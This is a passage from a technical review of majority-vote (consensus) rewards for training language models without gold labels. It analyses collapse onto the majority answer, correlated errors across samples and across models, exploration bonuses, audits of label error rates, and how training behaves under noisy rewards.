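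1. A format-only reward. Train a copy of the model on the same questions, and reward every attempt that ends in a readable answer. The gain from consensus is what remains above this. It is best to compare the runs at several points, because the answer can depend on when training stops. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, majority voting was 5.0 points ahead of the format reward after 150 steps and 13.3 ahead after 300, mostly because the format-trained model had got worse. There is also a cheaper check that needs no training. As Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue, reinforcement learning should at least beat putting some worked examples in the prompt.

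2. A random reward. This measures how much the model improves through the training procedure alone. Majority voting beat it by 11.4 points after 150 steps and by 5.7 after 300. Since random rewards can push a model either way by luck, one run isn't enough.

3. A second model family, with different pretraining data. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model. A failure on the second family doesn't make the first gain illusory, as Rahman and colleagues' work with Llama suggests, but it does limit how far anyone should generalise from it.

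4. Benchmarks newer than the model, or freshly generated problems. AIME 2025 postdates the training data of all the models Shao and colleagues considered. There, gold labels had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, by contrast, random rewards had added 10.2 points and gold labels 15.3.

5. The starting model's maj@k, reported next to its pass@1. Both figures should come from the best prompt available before training.

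All five need gold labels for scoring, so a developer with an uncheckable task would have to run them on a similar task with known answers.

### Why the starting vote matters

Suppose we ask a model 100 questions. On 70 of them, its most likely answer is right, and 60% of its samples give that answer. On the other 30, its most likely answer is wrong, and only 10% of its samples are right. Its pass@1 is 45%, but with enough samples its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

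Now suppose that training only sharpens the model, making each of those majority answers more likely. Pass@1 rises from 45% towards 70%, and maj@k stays the same. The model then needs fewer samples to reach the same accuracy, but its majority answers to the 30 questions it got wrong before are still wrong. To get well past 70%, the model has to start answering some of those 30 questions correctly, and sharpening can't explain that.

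After training, Zuo and colleagues' models scored well above their original majority-vote accuracy. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached a pass@1 of 83.4%, 17 points above its starting maj@64. On AMC, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished more than 20 points above its starting maj@16. One explanation is that what a model learns on some problems helps it on others, because the same parameters produce all its answers.

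I'd expect bad formatting to account for part of it, though.

The program can't count an answer it can't read, so poor formatting lowers both the starting majority-vote score and the starting pass@1. The starting maj@64 was 66.4%, but the same untrained model reached 75.4% in the other experiment, where its prompt included one worked example. The two experiments used different settings, but such a large gap suggests that the starting vote was a weak baseline.

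Results differ for a model that already formats its answers well. In Gkountouras and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored about 13 points below the untrained model's vote on AMC after TTRL. Shafayat and colleagues also found only limited improvements in maj@32 when they trained on the test questions.

In Wilson and colleagues' paired runs, the consensus reward's gain relative to gold labels depended heavily on the measure. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, the consensus reward had raised single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, about nine tenths of the 26.2-point gain from gold labels. But it had raised maj@64 by only 2.6 points, from 74.7% to about 77%, which is about a quarter of the 9.9-point gain from gold labels.

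## What a model converges to when it is rewarded for agreeing with itself

A consensus reward often improves a model's single answers more than its majority votes. To see why, suppose that before training, a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6. A majority vote of 15 samples is right about 79% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98%. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the same votes are right about 21% and 2% of the time.

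The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, assumes that voters choose independently between two options and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, adding voters raises the majority's accuracy towards 100%, as *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves. Researchers often cite the theorem to justify voting over a model's samples, but its guarantee is weaker than it seems.

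### What voting removes and what it leaves

Samples drawn separately from one model are independent once the question is fixed, because no sample influences another. But the theorem also requires each sample to be right more often than not on that particular question, and a good average across questions doesn't guarantee this. For example, two models could both be right 60% of the time overall, with model A right with probability 0.6 on every question and model B right with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. A majority vote over 101 samples raises model A's accuracy to 98% but lowers model B's to 50%. Voting removes the noise in a model's sampling but not its bias, so model B now gets nearly every question in the harder half wrong.

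Across a whole set of questions, bias shows up as correlated errors. If one of model B's samples is wrong, the question is probably from the harder half, so the other samples are probably wrong too. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studies voting in a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives a formula for how many independent votes N samples are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 votes. Telling different attempts to use different reasoning strategies did not reduce the correlation. Model B has a ρ of 0.375, so even an unlimited number of its samples would count as fewer than three votes. The formula still overstates how much voting helps Model B, since the majority of three independent votes, each with 60% accuracy, would be right 65% of the time.

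Voting across different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models that judged the same items. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72.0% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the outcome depends on the right answer's lead over the most common wrong answer. In both rows below, a single sample is right 30% of the time, and votes outside the top two answers are spread thinly over many others.

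| Right answer's share | Strongest wrong answer's share | Vote of 64 is right | Vote of 1,000 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 87% | almost always |
| 30% | 35% | 31% | 2% |

With enough samples, a vote identifies the model's most likely answer, or mode. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed to do this reliably grows with the inverse square of the gap between the probabilities of the top two answers, so halving the gap requires about four times as many samples. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) gives statistical guarantees that a vote has found the mode, but they don't guarantee that the mode is correct.

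### How the reward sharpens the model

He and colleagues work out what happens when a developer trains on the winner of the vote. They start from a standard objective in reinforcement learning. For one question, the new model π should maximise

(average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref. The number β sets the price of moving. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. This means that r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every response y, where r(y) is the response's reward. Rearranging gives the optimal policy:

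π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With a consensus reward, r(y) is either 1 or 0, so the optimum multiplies the probability of each majority response by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales everything. If the majority answer had a total probability of p, its new probability p′ satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

In other words, training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). The formula doesn't contain the correct answer at all.

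He and colleagues then treat the updated model as the new reference and repeat the process. Suppose the majority answer starts with a probability of 0.40, a rival has 0.30, and β = 1, so that each round multiplies the majority's odds by e, or about 2.72:

| Round | Odds of the majority answer | Its probability | Probability of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
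| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 13.39 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

If the rival is the right answer, pass@1 falls from 30% to 3% in three rounds. After five rounds the rival's probability is 0.5%. A set of 32 samples would then include it only about 15% of the time, so even a perfect checker would usually find no correct answer among them.

In the limit, the model always gives the majority answer. Its reasoning can still vary, because the solutions that reach that answer keep their relative probabilities. If the model were trained on each question separately, pass@1 would end at the accuracy of a majority vote over a very large number of samples taken before training, as in the earlier example of 100 questions.

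### What the theorem assumes

The result requires the majority answer to stay the same throughout training. He et al. argue that it does when the number of samples is large enough, because the majority answer is then the model's most likely answer, and each update makes that answer even more likely. *PowerFlow* (2026) reaches the same limit for votes among two or more samples, but it follows the average update, which ignores random variation in individual votes.

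The theorem also assumes that every update makes some minimum amount of progress. In practice, a training step moves only part of the way to the optimum, so real training converges more slowly. If each step covered a tenth of the distance, the majority answer's probability in the example would be 0.47 after three steps instead of 0.93. He et al. state that the remaining probability shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round, but their proof gives that rate only when every update reaches the optimum, and only as the majority answer's probability approaches 1.

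They checked the prediction on four MATH-500 problems, training on one at a time and drawing 1,024 samples per vote. On one problem, the majority answer's share of the samples rose from 13% at the first step to 39% at the tenth, 91% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The other three followed similar paths, and the majority answer never changed. But a typical training run uses only 8 to 64 samples per vote, and the larger votes here made the stability assumption more likely to hold.

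The result also depends on the reference model. He and colleagues measure each movement from the current model, so nothing pulls the model back to where it began. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses what happens when the reference is always the original model. Repeating the exact optimisation then changes nothing after the first round. In the example, the majority answer would stop at 0.64 and a correct rival would stay at 0.18, so a fixed reference suppresses a correct minority without eliminating it.

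How much protection this gives depends on β. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, give the coefficient in TTRL as 0.001. In the same formula, that value would multiply the odds by e^1000, so the stopping point would be practically indistinguishable from certainty.

### A test on single problems

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, again one at a time, for 100 passes each. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it reaches by always choosing the most likely next token. Training changed whether this answer was correct on only 3 problems, two of which went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already had, whether right or wrong.

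This experiment rewarded each sample by the average log-probability the model gave its tokens, not by majority vote, so it favoured responses that the model already gave a high probability. It is good evidence that this kind of self-reward mostly amplifies existing preferences, but only indirect evidence about majority voting. The three changes don't contradict the theory, because a greedy answer follows a single path through the possible tokens, and other responses may earn a higher reward. In the two problems that improved, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even while the greedy answer was wrong.

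### When two answers are close

If two answers start out almost equally likely, a few lucky votes can decide which one training reinforces. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated question with two close leading answers and eight samples per step. The answer that started second won 30% of the runs.

In the simplest version of the theory, where each answer has its own adjustable score, the runner-up's chance of winning depends on the starting gap between its score and the leader's, divided by the square root of the step size. With smaller steps, training averages over more votes before either answer gets far ahead. If the runner-up wins 30% of the time at one step size, cutting the step to a quarter would reduce its chance to about 15%.

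The team then trained three language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with ten options. They called a question decided once one option had a probability of 95%. They kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and the leading option never changed on any of the 1,792 questions in those sets after it was decided. A change in the leading option can be useful, because on 113 of the 500 questions they chose for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the leading option was wrong and the runner-up was right. But the reward does not distinguish changes that correct the answer from those that don't.

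In a real network, the options' scores also depend on shared parameters, so lowering an unpopular option's score can lower the favourite's too and put the runner-up ahead. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections before training and used them to predict which option would win. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. The method could show a developer which questions don't yet have a settled winner, where a few true labels would help most. So far it covers only single-token answers given without long reasoning beforehand.

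### Can exploration prevent collapse?

A common remedy is to add exploration, meaning any term in training that keeps probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang ask how strong it must be. In their simplest model, a sample's reward is the probability that another sample would agree with it, and a second term of strength c pulls all n possible answers towards equal probability. They find three regimes:

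- If c is below 1/n, training settles on one dominant answer.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), training spreads the probability evenly over all the answers.
- Between these boundaries, either outcome is stable, and the starting probabilities decide which one occurs.

With ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. When c = 0.20 and one answer leads while the other nine are equal, the lead disappears if that answer starts below about 24%. If it starts above 24%, it moves to about 76% and stays there. Preventing collapse is therefore easiest early, before any answer has built up a large lead.

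The boundaries depend on the reward, so a developer can't carry a setting over from one reward to another. For a majority-vote reward with groups of 16 and no division by the standard deviation, the boundaries are 0.36 and 0.77. Raising the sampling temperature doesn't count as exploration in this model, because it changes how fast collapse happens but not whether it happens.

A more targeted option is a bonus for rare answers. If N of the G samples in a group give the same answer, each receives a bonus of −log(N/G) times a coefficient. The bonus can succeed or fail depending on whether the developer adds it before or after GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

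For example, suppose a group of eight has nearly collapsed, with seven samples giving the majority answer and one giving another. With a coefficient of 0.6, each majority sample gets a bonus of 0.08 and the lone sample gets 1.25. Adding the consensus reward brings the totals to 1.08 and 1.25, so the lone sample scores higher than the rest. GRPO's normalisation keeps that order, so training makes the lone answer more likely.

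If the bonus comes after the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, it has to offset a much larger penalty. The standard deviation in such a lopsided group is only 0.33, so the division roughly triples the advantages from the consensus reward but doesn't scale the bonus.

| Rare-answer bonus, coefficient 0.6 | Advantage of each of the seven | Advantage of the lone sample |
|---|---|---|
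| None | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| Added before the division | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| Added after the division | +0.23 | −1.62 |

In general, a bonus added before the division reverses the push near collapse when its coefficient exceeds 1/log(G − 1), where G is the group size. For a group of eight, that threshold is 0.51. A bonus added after the division can also work, but its coefficient must exceed 1.55, about three times as much.

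Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, which they picked using the answer key so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of its readable answers were the same, and left out problems that had nearly collapsed before training or had too many samples without an answer. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems had collapsed. A bonus of 0.6 before the division kept the share of collapsed problems below 2% in all six runs, while the same bonus after the division left it at 62% to 77%.

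Preventing collapse had a price:

| Accuracy | Before training | Consensus reward | With the early bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| pass@32 | not reported | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Best of 32, chosen by a separate scoring model | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The plain consensus reward raised pass@1 to close to 50%, the level pure sharpening should reach when the model's initial majority answer is right on half the questions. The bonus kept more right answers among the samples but lost nearly all of that gain. Those extra answers are useful only to a developer who can pick them out. When the scoring model picked the answers, training with the bonus beat plain consensus training, but the untrained model did better than both.

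Exploration of this sort also can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that if the reward and the exploration term treat all answers alike, the average update never changes the order of the answers' probabilities. A wrong answer that starts ahead of the right one may lose its lead but won't fall behind. To reverse the order, training needs something that treats right and wrong answers differently, such as a checker.

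### Questions share parameters

All these results about order and convergence assume each question has its own model. But the questions share one set of parameters, so an update on one changes the answers to others. This can help, since training on one question sometimes corrects the answer to another.

Sharing also makes the winner on each question less predictable. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the option leading at the start won 68% of the time. They calculated that it would have won 83% if the questions had not affected one another. Questions that settled early kept pushing the rest towards their own winners.

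With enough training, a model rewarded for agreeing with itself can end up giving the same answer to every question. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that because questions share the model's parameters, chance majorities early in training start a feedback loop across questions. It proves that one shared answer is a stable end point under certain conditions, including a KL penalty too weak to outweigh the reward.

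Hwang and Hwang saw this with 64 multiple-choice questions. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to spread its choices almost evenly over ten letters, although one letter was still slightly favoured on 70% of the questions. They then trained it with a majority reward while gradually reducing exploration. By the end of all four runs, the model's most likely answer was the same letter for every question, and its accuracy was 12%.

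## Estimating how often the consensus is wrong

A consensus reward reinforces whichever answer gets the most votes, so a developer needs to know how often that answer is wrong. The label error rate is the share of questions where it is wrong, and the reward error rate is the share of individual samples that receive the wrong reward as a result.

### Wrong labels and wrong rewards

Suppose the most common answer is wrong in two groups of 16 samples. In the first group, five samples give that answer, three give the right answer, and the other eight give various other wrong answers. The five are rewarded when they should get 0, and the three get 0 when they should be rewarded, so 8 of the 16 rewards are wrong. In the second group, only two samples give the most common answer, one gives the right answer, and the other 13 each give a different wrong answer. Only 3 rewards are wrong, because those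 13 samples get 0, as they would with the gold label.

The scattered group also does less damage in training. Under GRPO, the advantages of the three correct samples in the first group add up to −2.0, while the one correct sample in the second gets −0.38. The total push towards the wrong answer is 7.4 in the first group and 5.3 in the second. A two-vote winner will also often lose the next vote, so later updates may push in another direction, whereas a confident wrong majority keeps winning. A unanimous wrong group is the exception, because its 16 rewards are all wrong but equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

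This helps explain how Zuo and colleagues got large gains on AIME 2024 with so many wrong labels. At the start of training, 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Correct labels always give correct rewards, so only about one reward in eight was wrong on the mislabelled questions. The base model's most frequent answer made up 16.6% of its predictions, so most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label.

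The 92% is only slightly better than the result of giving every sample a reward of 0. The model's pass@1 was 12.9%, so those rewards would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. It is more useful to report the share of rewarded samples that are correct and the share of correct samples that are rewarded. In the scattered group above, both figures are zero, even though 13 of the 16 rewards are right.

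### Auditing a sample

If experts can check some of the answers, even slowly, a developer can estimate the label error rate from a sample:

1. Draw questions at random from the training set, before looking at the votes.
2. Run the vote exactly as in training, with the same model, prompt, temperature, number of samples and answer extractor.
3. Ask the experts to find the answers without seeing the majority answer, which could sway them.
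4. Count the wrong majorities, and the samples that received the wrong reward.

If 45 of 300 majority answers are wrong, the estimated label error rate p is 15%. The usual 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of questions, which gives 15% plus or minus 4 percentage points. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

The average can hide large differences, so the next step is to break it down by vote share. The 45 errors might fall like this:

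| Majority's share of the votes | Questions | Wrong majorities | Label error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 120 | 6 | 5% | 2% to 10% |
| 50% to 75% | 100 | 12 | 12% | 7% to 20% |
| Under 50% | 80 | 27 | 34% | 24% to 45% |

These intervals use Wilson's formula, which is more reliable than the simple one when errors are few. Even if all of 60 unanimous answers are right, the true error rate for such answers could still be nearly 5%.

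A breakdown by difficulty works the same way, but the developer needs a measure of difficulty, such as an expert's rating, that is also available for the questions nobody can check. Otherwise the developer can't apply the results to those questions.

The experts' answer key can also be wrong, and so can the program that compares answers with it. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. Most of these wrongful rejections came from differences in language, format or notation. They also report that rule-based checkers accept, on average, 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. Suppose 5% of the majority answers are wrong and the checker also rejects 10% of the right ones. The measured error rate would then be 14.5%, nearly three times the true rate.

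Someone should re-examine by hand each majority answer that appears wrong and some of those that appear right. Rechecking only the apparent errors can only lower the estimated error rate.

### Unlucky votes and stable mistakes

Some of the 45 majorities may be wrong only because of the samples the model happened to draw. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates these from cases where even an unlimited vote would be wrong. Its analysis covers questions with two possible answers. Let B be 1 if the unlimited vote would be wrong and 0 if it would be right. Let V be the chance that a vote of m samples disagrees with the unlimited vote. The chance of a wrong label is then

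U = B + (1 − 2B)V

This equals V when the unlimited vote is right and 1 − V when it is wrong. If each sample is right with probability ρ, V is at most e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²), so V shrinks quickly as the developer adds samples.

For example, if ρ is 0.7 and the vote has 31 samples, the formula gives an upper bound of 8% on V. The exact value is about 1%, and two separate votes would give different majorities about 2% of the time. These figures depend only on how far ρ is from one half, so they are the same when ρ is 0.3. The majority is then just as stable, but it is wrong about 99% of the time.

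The study proves a limit on V but doesn't measure how often real majorities change between votes. A developer can measure that without gold labels by running the vote twice and counting the labels that differ. In the audit, they could also rerun the votes that produced the 45 wrong majorities, using many more samples. Majorities that become right were wrong by chance, and those that stay wrong are systematic errors. The researchers' training method updates more cautiously where the vote is close, but they acknowledge that it can't identify a stable wrong majority without outside help.

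One of their training runs used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where almost all the model's majority answers were wrong. The average vote share rose towards 100%, but almost all the labels stayed wrong and accuracy fell to zero. Anyone using live labels would therefore need to repeat the audit during training, since a 90% majority late in a run may be much less likely to be correct than one at the start.

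Changing the question can reveal errors that resampling answers to the same question misses. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reordered the answer options of 48 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in all three orders on only 56% of them, so some of its apparent certainty came from the position of the options. But many errors persist when the question is reworded. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) describes work by Zhang and colleagues on financial questions, which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly about 90% of the time. For 60% of the models' errors, the consistency score across rewordings was at least 0.8.

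### Vote share on harder questions

A developer might adapt the audit to harder questions by adjusting for their vote shares. Suppose that on the unchecked questions, 20% of majorities have at least three quarters of the votes, 30% have between a half and three quarters, and 50% have less than half. Applying the error rates in the table gives an estimate of 21% instead of 15%. This adjustment works only if majorities with the same vote share are wrong equally often on the audited and unchecked questions.

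Ideally, vote shares would be calibrated. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives an example in which four options receive 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the votes. The shares are calibrated if, across all questions with that split, the options are right 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the time. An audit doesn't need perfect calibration, because it measures the error rate at each vote share directly, but the relationship between vote share and error rate must hold on the new questions.

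On familiar short-answer tests, vote share is a useful guide. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reports that it tracks accuracy on tests such as MATH. Bahuguna found a much weaker relationship on GPQA's 198 graduate-level questions, using 64 samples from each of two small models:

| Majority's share of the votes | Qwen2.5-7B: majority right | Llama-3-8B: majority right |
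|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 questions |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 75% or more | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. For Llama, a large majority was no more reliable than a small one, although the last row has only 35 questions, so the true accuracy there could be from 16% to 45%. Qwen's large majorities were more reliable, but nearly half were still wrong. A developer who had audited an easier set and found a 5% error rate at this vote share would have greatly underestimated the error rate on these questions.

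Stronger models also often agree on wrong answers. In Ding's main experiment, 53 people on a graduate course each drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 models. The largest model gave at least 80% of its votes to one answer on 77% of the GPQA entries, and 48% of those majorities were wrong. In a smaller test with ten samples per question, such majorities were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7.

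GPQA may be an unusually bad case, because its wrong options are written to be plausible and the model has to pick one of four. On AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, GPT-4.1's majority answer was right just 17% of the time, but its average vote share was only 46%, so the split votes gave some warning that it was unreliable. A research question that humans can't check could resemble either test. It might not come with a list of options, but the model might still make the same tempting mistake in most attempts.

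Other signs of confidence don't solve the problem. Bahuguna also measured how strongly Qwen favoured the letter it chose over the other letters. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, Qwen typically favoured its chosen letter by odds of at least 780 million to one. Within a single question, this measure didn't distinguish right samples from wrong ones. Models' stated confidence is also biased. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models became more overconfident as the task got harder.

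Majority answers also become less accurate as problems get harder. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) sampled Qwen3-235B 12 times per question. The majority answer was right on 96.7% of GSM8K, 95.2% of MATH-500, 65.4% of a set of olympiad problems and 36.7% of AIME 2024. It was right on only 33.3% of GPQA, but that figure looks low for such a large model, and a four-model panel that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 36.9%, so the prompts or the grading may have played a part. The mathematics results alone are enough to show that the error rate on easy problems is a poor guide to the error rate on hard ones.

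### Easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalisation

Earlier research examined whether supervision can still help on tasks beyond those people can check. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on easier MATH problems and used them to score solutions to harder ones. The reward models remained useful, which suggests that the ability to judge solutions can carry over to harder problems, though their error rate may not stay the same.

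Burns and colleagues kept the tasks the same and used a weaker supervisor. They fine-tuned strong models on labels from weak ones and measured the "performance gap recovered":

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with gold labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If a supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 70%, and the same student trained on gold labels scores 80%, training on the supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. A student can therefore outperform its labels, but how much depends heavily on the task.

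An extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised recovery on the language tasks to nearly 80% for the largest gap between models. That is encouraging for self-training, but GPT-4 could correct a weaker model's labels because it often had knowledge that model lacked. A consensus label is already the answer the model gives most often, so the model has less independent knowledge to correct it with.

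Later results suggest limits to both ideas. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level of MATH-500 separately, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. Some of the gain on easy problems probably came from better formatting, so the difference doesn't only reflect how difficulty affects the labels. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor and student may have the same blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of such training by Goel and colleagues, which found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

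### What a second model adds

A developer can also compare the majority answers of two models. If each question has one right answer and the models differ on 20% of questions, at least one model is wrong on each of those questions. Their label error rates therefore add up to at least 20%, so at least one model has a label error rate of 10% or more. This comparison needs no gold labels, but the program must recognise equivalent answers or it will count false disagreements.

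The remaining 80% of questions give no upper limit on the error rate, because both models could be wrong on all of them. To estimate it, we have to assume something about how the models' errors are related. If the two models are equally accurate, make independent errors and are usually right, 20% disagreement implies that each is wrong about 11% of the time. But if each model is wrong on 10% of questions that the other gets right, and both give the same wrong answer on another 15%, they still disagree on 20% of questions, while each is wrong on 25%.

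Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that the independence assumption is poor. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models, drawn from more than 350 on two public leaderboards, on the questions both models got wrong. Ding did the same for GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions, and adjusted the chance level for each model's preference for certain answer letters.

| Models compared | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
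|---|---|---|
| 71 models on the HELM leaderboard (Kim and colleagues) | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard (Kim and colleagues) | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (Ding) | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Ding) | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 (Ding) | 50% | 27% |

Ding's comparisons involve only 12 to 15 shared errors each, and the Opus result could be due to chance. Some of the errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, which listed B for one question where all four models chose D. Kim and colleagues used much more data and found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better models may therefore be worse at catching one another's mistakes, even though they make fewer.

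Using different model families makes errors somewhat less correlated. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples of one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to judge product labels, found 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still did better than any single judge. The correlation can be higher in other fields. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of that must come from events that no one could have foreseen, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

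Adding more models doesn't guarantee a better label either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting didn't reveal which one. More complex ways of combining votes may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

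How often a unanimous panel is right depends on the subject. When all four of Liu's models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA. Liu found that in the shared GPQA errors, the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use.

Comparing models is still an easy way to find questions that need checking. But models that make the same mistake agree with each other, so the audit also has to sample questions on which they agree. Suppose two models agree on 80% of questions. Experts find that 8 of 100 randomly chosen agreed answers are wrong, and that the first model is wrong on half of the disputed questions. The first model's estimated label error rate is then 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 16%. A developer who counted only the errors on disputed questions would have estimated 10%.

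## How many wrong labels training can tolerate

If an audit finds that 15% of a model's majority answers are wrong, a developer still has to decide whether to train on them. Researchers study the harm from wrong labels by deliberately corrupting some of the rewards on questions with known answers. Models often tolerate a lot of random corruption. But the errors in a consensus reward are systematic, because it favours wrong answers that the model already tends to give, and experiments with labels of that kind are less reassuring.

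### When random errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a checker that sometimes rejects right answers and sometimes accepts wrong ones. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it rewards, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it rewards. Their analysis turns on the difference between the two, which statisticians know as Youden's index:

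J = TPR − FPR

A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a checker that ignores the answer has a J of 0. If a program flips each reward with probability e, J is 1 − 2e. Flipping 10% of rewards therefore gives a J of 0.8, 40% gives 0.2 and 50% gives 0.

For a single question, let p be the probability that the model answers wrongly. Under GRPO, Rad and colleagues find that p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

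Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J sets the direction:

- If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer, but more slowly than with a perfect checker.
- If J is zero, the reward gives no direction and the model drifts.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers take over and accuracy falls towards zero.

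The last factor is zero when p is 1, so training can't begin on a question that the model never gets right.

When half of a model's samples are right, σ is 0.5 whatever the flip rate, so flipping 40% of the rewards cuts the initial speed of learning to a fifth. Rejecting right answers also slows the final stage. Once few wrong answers remain, halving them requires training for about 1.4 times as long in total with a perfect checker, and twice as long if the checker rejects some right answers. The theory predicts that the wrong answers still disappear eventually, so noise changes the rate of learning but not the final accuracy.

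That prediction assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from a fixed reference model, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by e^(J/β), because label errors shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to J. If the reference model has a 40% chance of answering correctly and β is 0.25, error-free labels raise that chance to 97%, but labels with a J of 0.2 raise it only to 60%, however long training runs.

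*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also concludes that random flips make training end at a worse point. Gupta and Joshi report that flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points in the paper's experiments, depending heavily on the model. Those runs used a KL penalty but no clipping, and restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

### What J means for a majority vote

With a consensus reward, J varies from question to question. If the majority answer is right, every right sample gets a reward and no wrong sample does, so J is 1. If the majority answer is wrong and at least one sample is right, J is negative. The right samples get no reward, so the TPR is 0, and the samples that gave the majority answer do get one, so the FPR is above 0.

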